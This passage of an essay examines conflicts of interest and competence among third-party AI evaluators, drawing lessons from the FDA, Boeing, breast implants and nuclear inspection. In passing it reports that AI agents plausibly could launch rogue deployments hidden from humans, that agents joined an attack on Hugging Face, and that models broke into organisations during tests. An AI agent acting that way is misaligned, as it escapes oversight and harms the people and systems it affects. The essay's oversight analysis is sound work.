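The clearest account of a conflict that affected an AI evaluator's report comes from the evaluator itself. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the organisation admits that it relies on good relations with companies and that this influenced the work:

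- Any company could leave the exercise silently before it approved the release of its confidential information.
- METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared from the report without an explicit note.
- In some cases METR held back an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment.
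- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. If it is right, the conflict deprived readers of detail but did not change the main findings. Readers can't check this, because only METR and the company have seen what METR removed at the company's request.

One of the main arguments for generalist evaluators is that they can compare developers. METR had material from four developers but held back from comparing them, partly to keep all four willing to take part. A specialist who examined only one company would have had no comparison to withhold.

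METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a significant quantity of free tokens for using the companies' models.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to resemble established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo's policy still gives it a reason to please its clients, while METR's makes it dependent on donors. Nobody has measured which policy produces more accurate reports.

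Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want to be able to return. Both remarks are evidence of pressure, although Bauer-Kahan's, unlike Saurous's, is second-hand. Neither identifies a finding that an evaluator changed or dropped.

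### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Funding affected disclosure in the case of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and Epoch's contract had prevented it from telling them sooner.

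Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set OpenAI couldn't see. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That isn't good evidence of cheating, since the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power.

The contract kept readers and contributors from knowing who had paid, but nobody has shown that the funding changed a problem or a score. Epoch itself later found and published errors in 42% of the problems, so those errors don't show that the funding had an influence either. The mathematicians knew their subject, but many were poorly placed to protect the test's independence because they didn't know who the client was.

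### The offer to buy Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, before choosing it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says the price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

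A takeover offer can create a conflict of interest for a company, much as a job offer can for a person. Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI once considered paying billions for the company, and they might not want to spoil the chance of another offer. But they turned down a great deal of money to remain independent. They also want to sell to several developers, which gives them a reason to seem trustworthy to all of them but also a reason to avoid embarrassing any.

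In 2025, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, so OpenAI's main competitor owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. That stake could make Goodfire's reports on OpenAI harsher, though $1 million is small compared with Goodfire's valuation.

All of this is inferred from incentives, because Goodfire hasn't yet published an assessment that anyone could examine for bias. Its findings at OpenAI will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi comments that the arrangement closely resembles contract work. A contractor who helps a client debug its models can be very useful without being independent. This would become a problem if Goodfire later audited a model whose training it had helped correct.

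### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The two sides disagree about why.

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

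OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also says that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if someone broke a real rule while doing a job that required him to talk to METR.

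Other employees may now be more careful about speaking. Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones, CNBC reports. If he is right, this mainly limits what auditors find, because employees tell them what to look for. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also makes conversations with staff harder to use. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

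So far nobody has identified an audit finding that the dismissals prevented. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

### Unwelcome findings from evaluators who need access

Defenders of the current evaluators can point to their published findings. METR depends on developers' goodwill as much as any evaluator, yet its Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its findings for approval. METR staff also helped show how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and CNBC notes that OpenAI didn't pay METR for that work.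 METR later said publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and a version updated to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore check whether METR softened its view as Anthropic revised the report. METR has also published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

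A working relationship can even help an auditor discover problems. In one review of Anthropic's safety case, METR's follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunication about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Staff who expected a hostile report might have answered more cautiously.

Evaluators also have a commercial interest in a reputation for honesty, but the same interest didn't stop rating agencies from giving AAA grades to bad securities. A developer hires an outside evaluator partly to be believed, and a report from an evaluator known for leniency does little to make the developer more credible.

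These examples show that an evaluator who needs access can still publish bad news, but they are much less informative about how often bad news goes unpublished. In Gujarat, the researchers could count the false reports because the engineering colleges had measured the same chimneys. No one has a comparable count for METR, and a developer that disliked the early results of the risk exercise could have left before publication without the public learning that it had taken part. A second team with the same access would have to repeat some of METR's work to find out how much METR leaves out.

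## What other industries did when the best-informed reviewers were not independent

When few people understand a technology, most of them work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. Regulators must then either give up much of the best advice or accept advisers with something to gain. Social scientists call this the "shared pool" dilemma, because industry and government recruit from the same small group. Conflict-of-interest rules can disqualify the people who know a product best (McComas, 2005). For instance, owners of blood banks generally do not sit on the US government's committee on blood products.

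People who know how to train large AI models are a recent example of well-informed reviewers who are not independent of the industry they would review. Regulators of drugs, aircraft, breast implants and nuclear reactors faced the same problem earlier, and their responses ranged from excluding insiders to letting them inspect one another.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an expert with ties to a developer finds 80% of its problems but reports only half of them. An independent generalist finds 40% of the problems and reports 90% of those. By the formula for audit quality, the expert scores slightly higher, at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 against 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

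A mixed team could do much better than either an expert or a generalist alone, or no better, depending on who decides what goes into the report. The table assumes the expert would find everything the generalist finds, and more.

| Who audits | Problems known to whoever writes the report | Share of those reported | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 80% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Generalist alone | 40% | 90% | 0.36 |
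| Team: the expert tells the generalist everything, and the generalist writes the report | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Team: the expert keeps half of her own findings to herself | 60% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Team: both must agree to report a problem | 80% | 45% | 0.36 |

In the fourth row, the generalist finds 40% of the problems herself and learns of half of the 40% that only the expert can see. In the last row, a problem reaches the report only if both are willing to report it (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), so giving the expert a veto cancels the whole benefit of working together.

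All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the order of the first two rows. The generalist is better if the expert reports fewer than 45% of her findings, or if the generalist can discover more than about 44% of the problems. The generalist is also better if the expert's ties make her search less thoroughly, so that she discovers 70% of the problems instead of 80%.

The example also treats all problems as equally important. An expert with ties has the most reason to keep quiet about a problem that would stop a release. Suppose one problem in ten is that serious and she reports only 10% of those she finds. She could still report half of her findings overall, but her audit quality for serious problems would be 0.08. The generalist's would still be 0.36, unless serious problems are also harder for a generalist to see.

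Nobody has measured both factors in a real industry, but researchers and official inquiries have often found out which of them failed.

### Drug advisers with ties to drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult drugs and then makes the decision itself. The specialists it wants often run trials for drug companies, advise them or own their shares. Federal law bars a committee member from any meeting that could affect her finances unless the FDA grants a waiver. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA can grant one if the interest is too small to matter or if the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict.

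*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study the FDA commissioned, checked whether committee members with conflict-of-interest waivers knew more than the others. It scored 124 members on publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index and the others 0.31. Among members with waivers, those with more money at stake were no more expert than those with less. The index measures general scientific standing, so it can't show who knew most about the drug under review.

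Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people who could replace 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 scientists with equally strong records, but many of these would have needed waivers too, and nobody asked them whether they were willing to serve. The team concluded that it was "speculative" whether the FDA could assemble a panel without conflicts.

The effect of financial ties on votes depends on the kind of tie. In Pham-Kanter's (2014) analysis of 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011, members whose only ties were to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If members with no ties voted for a drug 60% of the time, these members would do so about 69% of the time. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had nearly five times the odds of members with no ties, which would raise the 60% to about 88%. But members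 with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

An earlier study, the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), found hardly any effect. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and other experts 62.6%. Excluding every vote by a member with a conflict would have changed the committee's result in only five cases among more than 400 drugs. The institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which would have welcomed this conclusion. A stronger reason for caution is that 89% of the conflicts from 2002 on involved a competitor. Counting all conflicts together mixes people who would gain from an approval with people who might lose by it, so their biases could cancel out. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review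 of 18 studies, also describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed.

Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. Waivers became less common, and between 2015 and 2024 no more than about 4% of participants in any year had one. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) reports that after the 2007 law, the average expertise of members fell sharply and, contrary to what Congress had wanted, members voted for approval more often. Less expert members may have noticed fewer flaws, or the law may have removed people with ties to competitors, who had a reason to be strict. Other things also changed after 2007, and a vote for approval isn't necessarily a mistake. Cooper and Golec also worked on the Searle study, so the two papers are not independent.

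Replacing experts with laypeople doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. From 2013 to 2022, nearly 38% of FDA committee meetings included a patient or consumer representative active in an advocacy group with drug industry funding, according to HealthDay's *Patient Reps on FDA Committees Often Have Pharma Ties* (2026). At 11% of meetings, the maker of the drug under review had funded the group.

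In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop drug company employees from serving as official members where the law allows, except in fields where only an employee has the scientific expertise. GAO found that in 2019 the agency had withdrawn its guidance on judging financial conflicts, and that it still hadn't replaced it in March 2026. Without that guidance, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA treats similar conflicts alike.

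An agency can also avoid the dilemma by not asking for advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that the FDA consulted its committees less and less between 2010 and 2021. When it departed from their advice, it usually approved a drug they had doubts about.

The voting studies suggest that an adviser who works with several competing companies may be safer than one who depends on a single company. By that standard, an AI evaluator with many developers as clients is safer than a consultant with one. However, METR's reluctance to compare developers suggests that ties to every company can create a bias in favour of the whole industry, which votes on single drugs would not reveal.

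### Boeing engineers who approved Boeing's designs

Aviation regulators chose to use insiders and supervise them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS kept pushing it down while the pilots tried to raise it.

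The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from a fairly mild system for high-speed turns to a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speeds. The panel asked whether poor communication contributed to the failure to examine the change's possible consequences.

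Boeing had presented the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft, so some of the rules that applied to it dated from 1967. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed designs, but that the procedure didn't require anyone to analyse how the changes would interact across the whole aircraft. It warned that when systems become complex enough, complying with every rule no longer guarantees safety. AI auditors who check whether a developer followed its own safety framework face the same problem.

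The panel also criticized the regulator's own expertise. It said there was "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports. It also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who did the FAA's work. It recommended that the FAA review the number of engineers in its Boeing oversight office, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

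The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system did not give Boeing's reviewers enough independence.

These findings do not show how much of the failure came from ignorance at the FAA and how much from conflicts of interest at Boeing. More specialists at the FAA would have asked better questions, but they might not have got honest answers. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

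The review panel did not object to delegation. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes it as writing that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently engaged. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and forbade managers to interfere with them.

It is hard to say whether the reforms have worked, because Boeing has not yet put a wholly new airliner through the reformed process. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions even while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. A later audit still found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories, according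 to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*). But missing bolts are a manufacturing fault, and the reforms mainly concerned how the FAA approves designs.

### The certifier that checked the implant maker's paperwork

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled most of its silicone implants with a cheap industrial gel instead of the medical gel it had declared. Under European law, a private certifier had to approve the company's design documents and quality system before it could sell the implants. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees.

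TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Its inspectors did not test an implant or examine PIP's purchasing records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told investigators that staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

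TÜV Rheinland's audits failed on discovery, the first factor in audit quality. No evidence has emerged that it knew about the gel and kept quiet. A chemist could have told the two gels apart in a laboratory, but only if she had thought to ask for a sample. An accountant might have caught the fraud by comparing how much medical gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold. Either would have had a good chance of catching it if she had looked beyond the documents the company offered her.

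The certifier may not have looked further because its client had chosen it, and a firm known for surprise visits might have lost customers. But in 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make such visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nonetheless held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

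An audit can also miss a danger because its standard does not cover it. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, give the example of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, where auditors had checked a garment factory against an industry code of conduct. The code did not cover the structure of the building, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. A structural engineer on the audit team would have helped only if someone had asked her to assess more than the code required.

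After the PIP scandal, the European Commission recommended that certifiers compare the quantity of materials a company buys with the quantity of products it makes. Newer rules require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and add review by independent expert panels for some high-risk devices. National authorities also supervise certifiers more strictly. These changes address what went wrong, but nobody can count the frauds they have prevented. However, too few certifiers qualified under the new rules to handle the work in time, and in 2023 the European Union gave manufacturers several more years to comply because hospitals might have run short of devices.

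### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies relied most on insiders. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The companies pay for it, and its teams include experienced staff from other plants. Roughly every two years, a team spends about two weeks at each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does its own inspections and can shut a reactor down.

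INPO had the knowledge, but its independence was doubtful because it worked for the companies it graded. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power nationwide. Each company therefore had a strong reason to want the others inspected strictly. INPO's president read out the grades to all the chief executives at a yearly meeting, and companies paid more to insure plants with bad grades.

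This pressure had little effect at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO criticised for years. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors in very harsh terms, and the company's top managers soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the government's power to punish.

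Two sets of inspectors can both miss the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it. NRC staff had wanted to shut the plant for inspection some months earlier, but the agency let it keep running for several more weeks. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision. A government regulator can therefore have conflicts of interest even though no company pays it to be lenient.

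American reactors became much more reliable after INPO began. They produced under 60% of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became rare. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and several troubled plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) attribute part of the later improvement to deregulation, which let owners profit from keeping their reactors running. INPO covered every American reactor, so nobody can separate its effect from those of the other changes.

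INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, on the grounds that staff speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they say. This may well help it find problems, but the public has to trust that somebody acts on them. Confidential audits of AI developers would likewise do little for customers and legislators who want to know whether a developer's claims are true.

### Why expert advice also involves policy

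Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubts that experts who are both knowledgeable and neutral would settle disputes like those in the four cases. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied scientific advisers to the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Regulators usually have to decide before the evidence is complete, so their advisers have to judge what the evidence indicates, how much evidence is enough, and which mistake would be worse. Scientists without any financial ties can disagree about the last two questions.

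In April 2026, for example, an FDA committee voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant, McKenzie reports in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. The trial measured how long the drug kept the disease from getting worse, and the FDA asked the committee whether that benefit was "clinically meaningful". Members kept returning to whether patients lived longer, which the trial was too small to show. More knowledge of chemistry or statistics could not have answered the FDA's question, because it depends partly on what patients should value.

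Jasanoff found that advisory bodies worked best when they negotiated these judgements with the agency and the people affected, and then agreed on where science ended and policy began. She did not think they could find that boundary in advance. In her view, they should aim for "serviceable truth", knowledge that satisfies scientists well enough to support a decision without making people at risk wait for certainty that may never come.

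Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, as METR had to do with Anthropic's models, also involves both science and policy. How sure an auditor should be before raising an alarm is partly a policy question, and neither virologists nor model testers have special authority to answer it.

The main objection to Jasanoff is that her account makes it hard to tell successful negotiation from capture, since a committee that gives way to industry may also reach an agreement that everyone involved accepts. The sociologists Collins and Evans raised a related complaint about her field in 2002. They argued that it had shown that politics enters into technical advice but offered no way of deciding who should count as an expert. Jasanoff replied in 2003 that societies themselves decide whose knowledge counts, and that researchers should study how they do it. That is a fair account of how expertise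 works in public life, but it is little help to a regulator who has to choose an audit team.

### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, thought that anyone who knew a disputed subject well had probably already taken a side, so he wanted other people to judge the experts' arguments. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he proposed an institution that newspapers soon called the science court. Experts on each side would present their case and cross-examine each other. The judges would be accomplished scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. They would publish their findings on the scientific facts and leave policy to elected officials.

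This would divide the work much as the better teams in the invented example do. Experts would supply knowledge, and people with fewer ties would decide what to publish. An expert's bias would do less harm because everyone would know which side she was on, and an equally expert opponent would answer her. The judges would need only what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

In 1976, a presidential advisory group recommended testing a science court, but the government never set up a permanent one. In Minnesota, Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers who feared the effects of a new high-voltage power line. The plan collapsed because the two sides couldn't agree on which questions the court should consider. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed, which a court restricted to scientific facts would have excluded.

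Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper argued that facts and values are too closely connected in such disputes for a court to rule on one without the other, and Jasanoff's work supports this view. A second objection is that opposing advocates may exaggerate their disagreement and obscure what they agree on. Somebody also has to choose the judges, so the argument about bias could just move to that earlier stage.

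Cross-examination also requires that both sides can see the relevant facts, and in frontier AI the developer controls most of them. Without the training records, an outside expert would have little evidence with which to challenge OpenAI's account of how it trained a model. A science court could still be useful for narrow questions on which outsiders have comparable data, such as whether a published test of hacking ability supports the conclusion a developer draws from it.

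### What the cases support, and where AI differs

None of the four industries solved the dilemma by removing insiders altogether. The FDA tried hardest to limit them, and its committees seem to have become less expert without becoming stricter. The FAA's experience suggests that a regulator that relies on insiders must employ enough experts of its own to recognize an incomplete answer. In the PIP case, someone needed to examine evidence other than what the company had prepared for the visit. Peach Bottom shows that insiders who discover a problem do little good unless someone with power over the company acts on it.

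These cases are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, which had a comparison group. Two of them are famous because they ended in disaster, while thousands of uneventful certifications attract no inquiry. Still, the four failures have different causes, so an industry that copied only one of the remedies, such as independent payment, would have left most of those causes in place.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, financial accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could be severe, risks were hard to predict and a few large companies dominated the market. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. But the paper describes who does the auditing and does not measure how well it works, so governments may have made the same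 mistake in several industries.

Hiring enough experts would be harder in AI than in most of these fields. Salaries are a rough sign of how scarce the skills are. Stein and colleagues give a typical salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, and METR's highest advertised salary is about four times that. Comparing a typical salary with a maximum overstates the gap, but few government agencies could pay anything close to METR's figure.

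AI also changes much faster. INPO can return to a reactor every two years and find largely the same machine, and the FAA could apply some rules from 1967 to an aircraft it approved in 2017. A retired reactor operator remains useful for years, but an expert's knowledge of training AI models can go out of date during a cooling-off period. Rules that exclude people with recent ties would therefore take more expertise from AI auditors than they take from the FDA.

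The small number of developers weakens two of the remedies. There are enough drug companies for an adviser to have ties to several competitors, which may balance her incentives, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. INPO's members had little reason to fear one another, since most American power companies were local monopolies when they founded it. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would be inspecting a direct competitor, and she might be too harsh or learn secrets that were very valuable to her employer. A serious accident could still bring strict regulation on all the developers, which would give them some of the shared interest that made nuclear companies willing to inspect each other.

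A laboratory can establish which gel is in an implant, and nuclear engineers broadly agree on what leads to a meltdown. AI differs most from these industries in that its experts disagree about the hazards themselves, including how likely models are to escape human control and what would count as an early sign of it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts were much more worried about extinction from AI than superforecasters were. A government that chose reviewers from one of these groups would partly determine their conclusions, even if none of the reviewers had ever taken money from a developer.

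## How accreditation can test an auditor's competence

Anyone who hires an auditor of frontier AI has to judge skills they probably lack. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can read impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether those people have ever done the work. He would start by building a system of accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that an auditor is competent for a stated scope of work. Clients would then have to trust that body, but they wouldn't have to examine the auditor themselves.

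### From the standard to the audited company

Suppose a British firm sells AI software to hospitals and wants to show that it manages the software responsibly. It hires a certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has already assessed the certifier by reading its files, questioning its staff and watching them audit a client. When a hospital sees the UKAS mark on the firm's certificate, it relies on both the audit and UKAS's assessment of the certifier without checking either itself.

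Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always doubt the impartiality of auditors whose clients pay them, so someone above the auditors has to enforce the rules. Accreditation bodies in turn review one another under international agreements.

A fault anywhere in this chain affects the customer. TÜV Rheinland was officially authorised to certify breast implants throughout the years when PIP filled its implants with industrial gel. If the standard doesn't require auditors to check purchasing records, an accreditor who assesses auditors against that standard won't notice when they skip those records.

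### Organisations, people and methods

An accreditor assesses an organisation's staff, procedures and protections against pressure from clients. A certified individual, by contrast, keeps her certificate when she changes jobs. In 2023 a group that included Brown and Rumman Chowdhury founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification for individuals, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). Brown argued that the debate about standards overlooked the people who would have to apply them.

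An accreditor can also approve a test method. A water laboratory has to show that its method for measuring lead is accurate, and its accreditation names that method. Similarly, an AI accreditor could approve a particular test of a model's hacking ability, with the tools and the number of attempts fixed.

None of these approvals can replace the others. An accredited firm may lose its only virologist, and certifying a virologist doesn't ensure that their employer has rules on conflicts of interest. Even an accredited firm with certified staff may use a test as faulty as the original FrontierMath.

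Every accreditation has a scope. A laboratory that can measure lead may not be qualified to count bacteria, and it can't put the accreditor's mark on a bacteria report unless its scope covers that test. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for frontier AI, with tiers of certification and "specialty endorsements". A security firm could qualify to judge whether a thief could steal a model's weights, but it would have to bring in someone with the biology endorsement to judge whether the model could help someone make a virus.

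Limiting each auditor's accreditation to a scope removes part of the dispute between generalists and domain experts, because nobody has to decide which group is competent in general. But it also creates gaps between scopes. An AI agent that breaks into a DNA manufacturer's ordering system is a danger in both security and biology, and two specialists who each keep to their scope could both leave it out. The lead auditor would need an endorsement for that role, and examiners would have to test whether she notices such cases.

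### ISO/IEC 42006 and management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to an accreditation standard for AI auditors. It applies to certifiers who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard for all certifiers of management systems. Under that standard, certifiers may not advise the companies they certify, and the people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including what BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, calls "clear competency frameworks" for auditors.

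BSI argues that the market needs this because hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many develop AI themselves. It warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells the standard and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains if customers distrust unaccredited certifiers.

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company runs some part of its work. An auditor of an AI management system checks whether the company has listed the risks of its AI, made somebody responsible for each, and followed its own procedures. She would probably notice if a developer had skipped a test that its policy requires. But ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for these systems, sets no limit on how much help a model may give someone who wants to grow a virus, and she can finish the audit without prompting a model. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC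 42001 certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into three organisations during tests. The certifier may still have done its job well, because it probably didn't have to check whether a test machine could reach the internet.

Meeting ISO/IEC 42006 therefore mainly shows that a certifier's auditors are competent in the audit process and know enough about AI to follow what a company tells them. A certifier could meet the standard without being able to test a frontier model.

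### AEF-1

The evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), through the AI Evaluator Forum. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for each evaluation. According to NPR, the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

One of the standard's access conditions is that evaluators have enough time, often at least 20 business days. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor of the developer owning shares in the evaluator, and say whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, lists work by METR, Transluce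 and SecureBio as early adoption of the standard.

Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator can fill in the checklist truthfully and still have a serious conflict of interest. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one team member was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". His evidence for the talks is METR's own disclosure, which went further than that question required. He also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer from controlling its competitor's evaluator. In a similar case, American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

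The conditions that Bak-Coleman quotes all concern the terms on which an evaluator works, not skill, so a team that has no idea how to elicit a model's abilities could meet them. The Forum's letter does ask for expertise. It wants developers to embed several organisations across the main areas of risk, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", but it doesn't explain how anyone would verify that expertise. Governments are working on the same problem. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives third-party evaluators guidance from ten members, including Britain, Japan, the United States and the European Union.

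### Four ways to check competence

Accreditors in other fields mostly rely on four kinds of check:

| Check | What the examiner does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Reads degrees, exam results and past work | Whether the person can do this job now |
| Witnessed audit | Goes along on a real audit and watches | How the auditor behaves when nobody is watching, and anything that both of them overlook |
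| Re-performance | Repeats part of the audit and compares results | Who is right, if the results differ and the question is one of judgement |
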